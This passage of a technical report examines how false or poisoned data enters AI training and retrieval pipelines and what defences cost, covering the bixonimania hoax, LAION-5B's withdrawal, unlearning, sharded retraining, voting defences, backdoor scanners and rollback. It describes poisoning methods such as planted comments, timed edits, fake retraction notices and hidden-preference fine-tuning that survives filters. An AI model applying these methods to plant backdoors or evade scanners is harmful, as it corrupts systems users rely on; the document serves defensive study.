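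The preprints contained obvious jokes, such as thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that the entire paper was made up. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when given symptoms, the chatbots suggested bixonimania after ruling out more common conditions and being told about long hours in front of a screen.

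Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show how material enters training data through Common Crawl. But the answers came only weeks or a few months after the posts, which makes retrieval a more likely explanation than training, especially for Copilot, which was part of Microsoft's search engine. The experiment did not distinguish between the two.

The invented disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. In November 2024, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients, described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of dark circles around the eyes and cited a source for it. *Cureus* retracted the study 16 months later, giving as its reason three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease" (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*). The authors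 disagreed with the decision.

The notice does not contain the word "bixonimania". Someone who searches for that word may find the paper without finding the notice, and a model trained on both has to infer which disease was fictitious. The preprint server has also removed the two hoax papers, including the jokes that showed they were fake.

Publicity has probably done more than the retraction to correct the record. Bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page and many news articles that describe it as a hoax, so later models have plenty of text to learn the truth from. Ordinary retracted claims don't get this kind of attention.

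### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

A dataset's publisher can withdraw it too. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to captioned images, contained 1,008 links to known or likely images of child sexual abuse. The non-profit LAION took the dataset offline and asked anyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected material.

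LAION (2024) reports that it cleaned the list without opening any of the links. Child protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes of known abuse material, and LAION compared them with hashes of the linked images. It had computed the image hashes in 2023 as a defence against altered images, in response to Carlini and colleagues' research on data poisoning. LAION removed 2,236 links, many of them probably dead, and released the new version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024.

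Holders of LAION's old list can compare it with the new one and delete whatever the new one lacks, but LAION can only urge them to do this. The comparison does not reveal which links led to illegal images, because LAION also removed tens of millions of other links.

The new list also left existing models unchanged. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen had all disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B. In December 2023, Thiel had called on websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion that people used to generate abusive images, according to PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*.

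That version stayed on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for another eight months. The company Runway removed it the day before LAION released the clean list and called the removal a "planned deprecation", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. Even retraining without the 2,236 links might not have been enough, because an image generator can combine what it learned from separate, legal pictures.

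### Checking papers at retrieval

The quickest remedy is for a search system to check each paper against a list of retractions before passing it to the model. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend using Crossref, which registers papers' identifiers and distributes Retraction Watch's database, or the notices in PubMed. The system can then leave out a retracted paper or label it clearly. Thelwall's result of eight out of nine suggests that models usually take a label in the title into account. Labels are better for a general assistant, since people may have good reasons to ask about a retracted paper.

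A lookup by identifier will miss a news article about the retracted paper, or a copy of the paper without its identifier. The lookup also does not change the model's weights, so the model may still repeat the paper's claim when it answers without searching.

### Training on the correction

A developer can instead train the model further on corrections. Training on retraction notices alone seems to work poorly, since the models Thelwall tested had probably seen reports of many famous retractions and still failed to connect them with the papers. It should help to write training examples about the claim itself, such as questions about bixonimania with answers explaining that it was a hoax. In Yang and colleagues' experiment with news events, small models learned new facts far better from question-and-answer pairs than from ordinary articles.

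The developer must write these examples for every important claim, and a correction written for one wording of a claim may not work for others. The method therefore suits a dangerous medical claim but is impractical for thousands of obscure papers.

### Machine unlearning

Approximate unlearning makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. A simple version takes repeated steps of the form

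w_new = w + η∇L_forget(w) − η∇L_keep(w).

Here w is the model's weights, η is the step size, L_forget is the model's error on the text to forget, and L_keep is its error on ordinary text. The first gradient term raises the error on the text to forget, and the second limits how much the error on ordinary text rises as a result.

A model may still contain knowledge that a developer has tried to remove through unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested what happens when a developer stores an unlearned model's weights with less precision, a common way to save memory. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's general abilities, the model retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before this step and 83% after it. These methods change the weights only slightly, so rounding can undo the change.

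A retracted claim is also harder to define than a document. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, answered confidently from an invalidated claim. A model may have learned such a claim from the paper, from work that cites it and from press reports, so forgetting the paper's exact words might not remove the claim.

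Erasing a retracted paper from a model can be the wrong aim. A parent who asks about Wakefield's paper needs to hear that *The Lancet* retracted it, and a model can't provide that information if the paper has been erased from it.

### Retraining one part

Retraining without the source removes its direct influence, but it can take as much computation as the original training. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce this work. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model that learned from it.

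With 20 equal shards, one deletion affects 5% of the training. If k deletions fall at random, each shard has a chance of (1 − 1/20)ᵏ of escaping all of them, so the expected share that needs retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/20)ᵏ.

For ten deletions this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For 50 it is 92%, which eliminates most of the saving. Removing ten copies of the false Aldmere report scattered across the shards would therefore take about eight times as much retraining as removing one. If the developer had put all ten in the same shard, the figure would be 5% again, but the developer would have had to recognise the copies before training.

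Slicing reduces the amount of retraining further. The developer feeds each shard to its model in stages and saves the weights before each stage. A deletion then requires retraining only from the stage that introduced the document. With ten equal stages, each used once in order, a random deletion requires repeating 5.5 stages on average, which reduces the retraining from 5% to 2.75% of the full training. If a live pipeline orders its stages by date, removing yesterday's article requires little retraining, but removing a paper retracted after 33 months requires much more, because nearly everything in its shard came later.

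In tests by Bourtoule and colleagues, SISA made retraining 4.63 times faster on records of shopping habits and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers. On a harder image task, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy. Large language models would probably lose more accuracy, since each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text. The developer would also have to run all 20 to answer a question. SISA is therefore more practical for a spam filter or another small classifier than for a leading AI assistant.

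### When the retraction is false

A pipeline that deletes a source whenever it finds a retraction notice gives outsiders a way to remove true information. Suppose the newspaper had been right that Aldmere's water was unsafe. Someone who wanted to hide this could publish a fake correction or send the developer a takedown request in the newspaper's name. The notices that Thelwall's models invented show that a convincing one is easy to produce. The attacker would need only one successful notice, whereas planting a false claim in a model's weights may take hundreds of documents.

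Genuine notices can be wrong too. Vence reports in *BMC Revises Retraction* that BioMed Central retracted a paper over suspected manipulation of peer review, then revised the notice after the authors' institution found that they had taken no part in it. The *Cureus* notice poses a different problem, because it states that the journal no longer trusts the paper but does not identify an error in the measurements of the 250 patients.

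A developer should accept a retraction notice only from the publisher or an established registry, and match it to the exact document. Even then, withholding the document from training is safer than deleting it, because the developer can restore it if the notice turns out to be false. If the developer has already removed the document from a model's weights, restoring it means training on it again.

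## Which defences reduce the exposure, and what does each cost?

For most live pipelines, the most useful defences are simple: waiting before training on new text, fetching each page again at the end of the wait, limiting how much any one source can contribute, and keeping old versions of the model. These measures make the data less fresh, reduce its coverage or take up storage. Scanners that search a finished model for backdoors now find many simple ones in small models, but a planted opinion has no trigger for them to find.

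### At collection

A content hash stops someone who buys an expired domain from swapping the file behind it unnoticed. The check needs a trusted first copy, so it suits image lists and published snapshots but not a page that a crawler is seeing for the first time. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, makes the same point about crawled pages. Hashing takes little computing power, but strict checking also rejects files that changed for harmless reasons. For the image dataset CC3M, it would have rejected more than half of the images still online.

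The agencies also recommend that sites such as Wikipedia copy their articles in random order, so that nobody can time an edit precisely. If a copying run lasts 120 hours and volunteers undo a bad edit after one hour, someone who knows only the dates of the run has about a 1 in 120 chance (0.8%) of getting the edit copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated 6.5% for well-timed edits under the old fixed order. Random order has almost no downside, but it does not help against an edit that nobody notices. The agencies' other suggestion, holding edits back for review, delays honest edits and works only if the reviewer can recognise a bad one.

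Waiting and then fetching each page again before ingesting it stops only the false reports that somebody corrects in the meantime. For a pipeline that collects 10 million pages a day, a three-day wait means storing 30 million pages and making 10 million extra requests daily. This costs little compared with training, so the main drawback is the three-day delay in getting new data.

Limiting each source's share of the data stops one prolific site from dominating a subject. A cap of 100 pages per site would reduce the Pravda network's English-language site from roughly 40,000 pages in Common Crawl to 100. But the network's 182 domains and subdomains could still contribute 18,200 pages if each had its own cap, so it is better to apply the cap to each owner where the developer can identify one. The cap would also discard most of a large newspaper's pages, and it would do nothing about comments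 spread across thousands of other people's sites.

Graf and colleagues propose three defences against such comments, though they did not test them:

- The extraction program could remove comments, or filter them separately from the article above them. Removing all visitors' text would be a mistake on a help forum, where visitors write the useful answers.
- The developer could give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account. By the researchers' own counts, these make up only about 0.8% of crawled pages, so the loss would be small, but anyone willing to register could still post elsewhere.
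- The developer could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat new comments as riskier. This needs an earlier copy, and about a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot had never appeared in a crawl before. A breaking news story never has an earlier copy.

Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and moderating comments. Most of the pages with comments run on WordPress, so stricter default settings there could protect many sites at once. The owners would bear most of the cost, although AI developers would share the benefit.

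### Before training

Deduplication did nothing to stop planted comments in Graf and colleagues' experiment. Their program compared whole documents, so it treated pages with different articles as distinct even if the comments below them matched. A program that removed repeated passages would catch a comment pasted on many sites, but it would miss reworded versions and delete legitimate quotations.

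For crawled data, the NSA recommends trusting an item only when it appears on many sites. The developer has to count independent sites before deduplication removes the copies. This test would reduce coverage by rejecting local stories that only one site reported.

Some defences look for training examples that are statistically unusual or harmful. According to Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST (2025), they work better when the poison makes up a fairly large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. An early method by Nelson and colleagues rejects an example if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This is feasible for a spam filter, but not for a language model, which would have to be retrained for every document.

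Zhang and colleagues found that existing curation filters judge a document's format and not whether it is correct. Fact-checking would fill that gap, but because planted pages are rare, it could remove far more honest pages than planted ones. Suppose one page in 10,000 contains a planted falsehood, and a fact-checking program catches 90% of these while wrongly rejecting 1% of honest pages. From a billion pages, it would remove 90,000 planted ones and about 10 million honest ones, and miss 10,000 planted ones. Losing 1% of the honest pages might be acceptable for an archive, but in a live feed the rejected pages would probably include many new reports that no reference source had confirmed yet.

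Developers can check code by running it in an isolated environment. A good set of tests would expose many of the invented functions and logical errors in Poison Fountain's code, which a syntax check misses. But much of the code on the web comes without tests and needs other software to run. Code that works but leaves out a security check would pass unless someone had written a test for that check.

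Rewriting pages with a model removes most odd trigger strings but keeps about two thirds of planted claims. It can also fail against influences that nobody can see in the text. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden preference for a target such as the United Kingdom, after filtering out open references to it. The preference survived all 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every answer. Unlike the preference for owls in the subliminal learning experiment, it also passed between unrelated models.

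Their datasets were usually 100% poisoned, which an outsider could rarely achieve. The effect also depended on the share rather than the number of poisoned examples, so adding clean data should weaken it. The NSA recommends adding clean data as a general defence, so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Five months after that advice came out, Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents could plant a backdoor regardless of how much clean text surrounded them. More clean data may therefore protect against some kinds of poison, but a developer should not rely on it.

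### Voting between separately trained models

Levine and Feizi (2020) designed a defence for classifiers, Deep Partition Aggregation, that offers a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the training examples into k separate groups and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group using only that example's content, so adding one example cannot move any of the others to a different group. The models then vote, and the answer with the most votes wins.

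A poisoned example can affect only the model that trained on it. In the worst case, it switches that model's vote from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, the number of added or removed examples that cannot change the result is

r = ⌊(a − b)/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. (If the runner-up would win a tie, b counts as one higher.)

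Suppose 50 models vote on whether an email is safe, suspicious or spam. Spam gets 31 votes, suspicious gets 16 and safe gets 3. Half the gap between the top two is (31 − 16)/2 = 7.5, which rounds down to r = 7. Seven poisoned examples could at worst change the vote to 24 against 23, and spam would still win. An eighth could make it 23 against 24, and suspicious would win. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may belong to a different group. The result is therefore guaranteed to hold against only three altered examples.

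On images of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, the number fell to nine. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger has no effect on an unpoisoned model. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its central conjecture is true, this kind of voting is close to the best possible defence when the individual models learn as much as possible from little data.

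The method does not scale easily to large language models. As with sharded retraining, each of the 50 models would learn from only 2% of the text, and all 50 would have to run to answer a question. Votes are also harder to count, because two models can word the same correct answer differently. The models could vote on each token instead, but then a narrow vote on one token could change the rest of the answer.

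The guarantee would also be too weak. Even if all 50 models agreed, it would cover at most 25 planted documents, so protection against 250 would take at least 500 models, all in agreement. Voting might protect better in practice, because the guarantee assumes that one document is enough to control a model's vote. If each model needed 250 documents before it learned the backdoor, an attacker would need about 6,500 to control 26 of the 50. Nobody has tested this on large language models.

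Voting is more realistic for small classifiers, such as the one that selects pages for training. A developer could also assign whole websites, rather than single pages, to groups. By the same reasoning, the 31–16 vote would then be safe against seven poisoned websites, however many pages each published.

NIST lists differential privacy as another way to limit the influence of individual examples. This method adds noise during training, which may make the model less accurate. A model that learns little from any single document will also be slow to learn a fact that only one newspaper has reported.

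### Testing the finished model

A fixed set of questions is the test that takes the least effort to run on every new version. It can reveal general damage and false claims that the developer already knows about. It is much less useful against a backdoor, even when the questions concern the model's job. For example, in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the largest poisoned agents chose the right first word of a command 67.2% of the time at the end of training, compared with 64.6% for a clean agent.

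Scanners look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Models often memorise poisoned examples, so Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* has a model generate text, looks for strings that recur, and ranks them as possible triggers by how they affect the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

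Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have a 51% chance of flagging none of the 13. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a developer who released a new version every five hours would have to investigate a false alarm about every four days.

The scanner can also miss backdoors that rarely show up in generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a model whose backdoor involved an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated passages related to the backdoor. The test used one model and short passages, but it suggests the 88% may not hold for other kinds of backdoor.

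Another method looks for backdoors in the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), it at first flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in the same test. The models were small, and for one model family the threshold was based on a single clean example. In a live pipeline, a developer who lowers the learning rate to limit the effect of new data could cause similar false alarms.

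Planted preferences need a different kind of search. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied models that learned to insert a particular name, phrase or type of word whenever they did a certain task, such as writing a short verse. Their method compares the model before and after fine-tuning. Both versions read the same text, and the program measures how much their predictions of the next token differ:

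D = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2.

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible token, and D is zero if p and q are identical. The program averages D over many prompts for each of 141 tasks and selects the three tasks with the largest averages. It then runs both versions on prompts from those tasks and searches the answers for phrases that the new version repeats and the old one never uses. If one such phrase appears in at least 60% of the new version's answers, the program reports poisoning.

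Sun and colleagues tested the method on 216 poisoned models, each fine-tuned on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 to 50 poisoned ones. The method detected stronger attacks more reliably and raised few false alarms on clean models. Because of its 60% threshold, it would miss a brand name that appeared in a third of the answers.

Frequent updates could also cause false alarms, because a model that has just learned this week's news should use names that last week's version did not. After an election, for example, the new prime minister's name could look like planted content, so a person would have to review the results.

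No scanner can rule out every backdoor. NIST cites a result that, without assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data. NIST therefore also recommends designing applications as if the model were untrustworthy. If Hu and colleagues' agent ran in an environment that blocked downloads from unknown addresses, the harmful command would fail whether or not anyone had found the backdoor. The agent would also be less useful, since programmers often want it to download things.

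### Staged release and rollback

A developer can release a new version to 1% of users first and wait for complaints. Suppose those users have a million conversations a day, and one conversation in 100,000 contains a planted falsehood. About ten people will see it on the first day, but the developer will only find out if one of them recognises and reports it. Users will probably report a model that praises every bad idea, but probably not one that recommends one boiler manufacturer too often. The trial will not reveal a backdoor if no user types its trigger. It also delays the update by a day, which is a long time in a five-hour release cycle.

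Checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model, let the developer undo an update. At two bytes per weight, a model with 500 billion weights takes one terabyte. If the model is updated every five hours, keeping every version for 30 days would take 144 terabytes, and several times more if the developer also saves the data needed to resume training. To save space, the developer could keep every version for a week and one version a week for six months, about 60 in all. Going back to an older checkpoint might then mean repeating up to an extra week of training.

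Rollback also removes everything the model has learned since the checkpoint. If each day's update takes two hours of training and somebody discovers planted news text after 30 days, repeating the month without it takes 60 hours. Repeating the month is harder for a model that learns from user feedback, because most of the saved feedback concerns answers from versions that the rollback erased, and feedback on another version's answers is less useful for training. The developer may have to collect new feedback, which makes a late discovery more expensive.

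### What official guidance asks for

NIST's taxonomy describes attacks and defences but sets no requirements. For data from the web, it recommends filtering the data and checking downloads against published hashes, but warns that finding poison in a large dataset "may be very difficult". Most of the backdoor defences it reviews were made for image classifiers with fixed triggers. The taxonomy also warns that continuous updates create risks, citing the attacks on Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal, but gives no procedure for checking each update.

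The guidance from NSA and its partners is also voluntary, but more practical. They ask organisations to keep a signed record of every change to their data and to check its certificate before each training run. If the check fails, organisations should stop training and audit the whole database. NSA and its partners also call for verification whenever "new data or user feedback" enters a model. A developer with a five-hour cycle would have to verify its data almost five times a day. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now, yet they describe filtering by the largest developers as "a best-effort endeavor".

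One piece of advice from the NSA and other agencies could mislead operators of live pipelines. The agencies suggest that slow changes in a model's performance probably reflect drift, meaning ordinary changes in the data, while abrupt changes are more likely to be attacks. But ordinary data can also change abruptly, as when an election changes the news overnight, and an attack may barely affect performance, as with the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents.

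The EU AI Act is binding, but its rule on data poisoning covers only systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires developers to include measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", but does not list which measures count. For systems that continue to learn after release, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become input for later operations. This covers a model learning from its own mistakes, but the article has no specific rule for checking new data that outsiders supply between updates.

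Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk obligations. The European Commission now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. The EU already requires training summaries that disclose where data came from, but this requirement does not oblige developers to check the data for poison.

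### Fresh data in the weights or in the index?

The table compares the defences for the three routes by which new data reaches a system.

| Defence | Periodic crawl | Frequent weight updates | Search index | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Good for listed files and published snapshots | Little use for new pages | Little use for new pages | Rejects harmless changes |
| Random collection times | Good against short-lived edits | Good against short-lived edits | Little use if updates are hourly | Almost none |
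| Delay and second fetch | Good | Good | Defeats the purpose of a fast index | Days of freshness |
| Limit per source | Good against prolific sites | Good, if it also covers user accounts | Good against one site filling the results | Honest material |
| Separate handling of comments | Promising but untested | Web pages only | Promising but untested | Useful discussion |
| Comparison across crawls | Only for pages seen before | Little use for news | Little use for news | Storage |
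| Deduplication | Removes whole-page copies | Removes whole-page copies | Stops copies filling the results | May keep the wrong version |
| Fact and code checks | Partial | Partial, with little time | Partial, with very little time | Computing, unconfirmed news |
| Rewriting by a model | Removes odd triggers, keeps most claims | Same | Same | Computing, new errors |
| Voting | Small classifiers only | Small classifiers only | Does not check documents | Accuracy, running many models |
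| Backdoor scans | Many fixed triggers | Same, but at every release | None | Computing, false alarms |
| Staged release | Good against obvious faults | Good against obvious faults | Possible for index updates | Slower release |
| Rollback | Slow | Good if somebody notices soon | Deleting the page is enough | Storage, repeated training |

Keeping fresh news in a search index instead of training on it makes errors easier to remove but does little to keep them out. Most of the publicly known cases in which someone successfully manipulated a chatbot worked through retrieval.

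Whether an index or a trained model does more harm depends on how quickly somebody notices the false report. As an invented example, suppose that an index containing the false Aldmere report makes half of all answers about the town's water wrong, while a model trained on the report gets 5% wrong until it is replaced 60 days later. The trained model causes the equivalent of three days of entirely wrong answers. The index causes 0.125 days if it drops the report after six hours, but 30 days if the report stays for all 60. A developer who moves news into an index therefore still needs people to monitor it.

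A reasonable compromise is to put a news article in the search index immediately, but train on it only after waiting a few weeks, fetching it again and checking for corrections. The model then learns lasting changes in language and knowledge without learning every claim that was online only briefly. The drawbacks are that the system has to search for each question about recent events, answers more slowly, and gives worse results when it is offline or fails to search when it needs to.

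This compromise doesn't work for user feedback, which teaches a model how to behave and must change the weights to have its full effect. A developer who wants to learn from feedback within hours can limit each account's influence and keep checkpoints, but can't wait a few weeks, because the feedback would be out of date.
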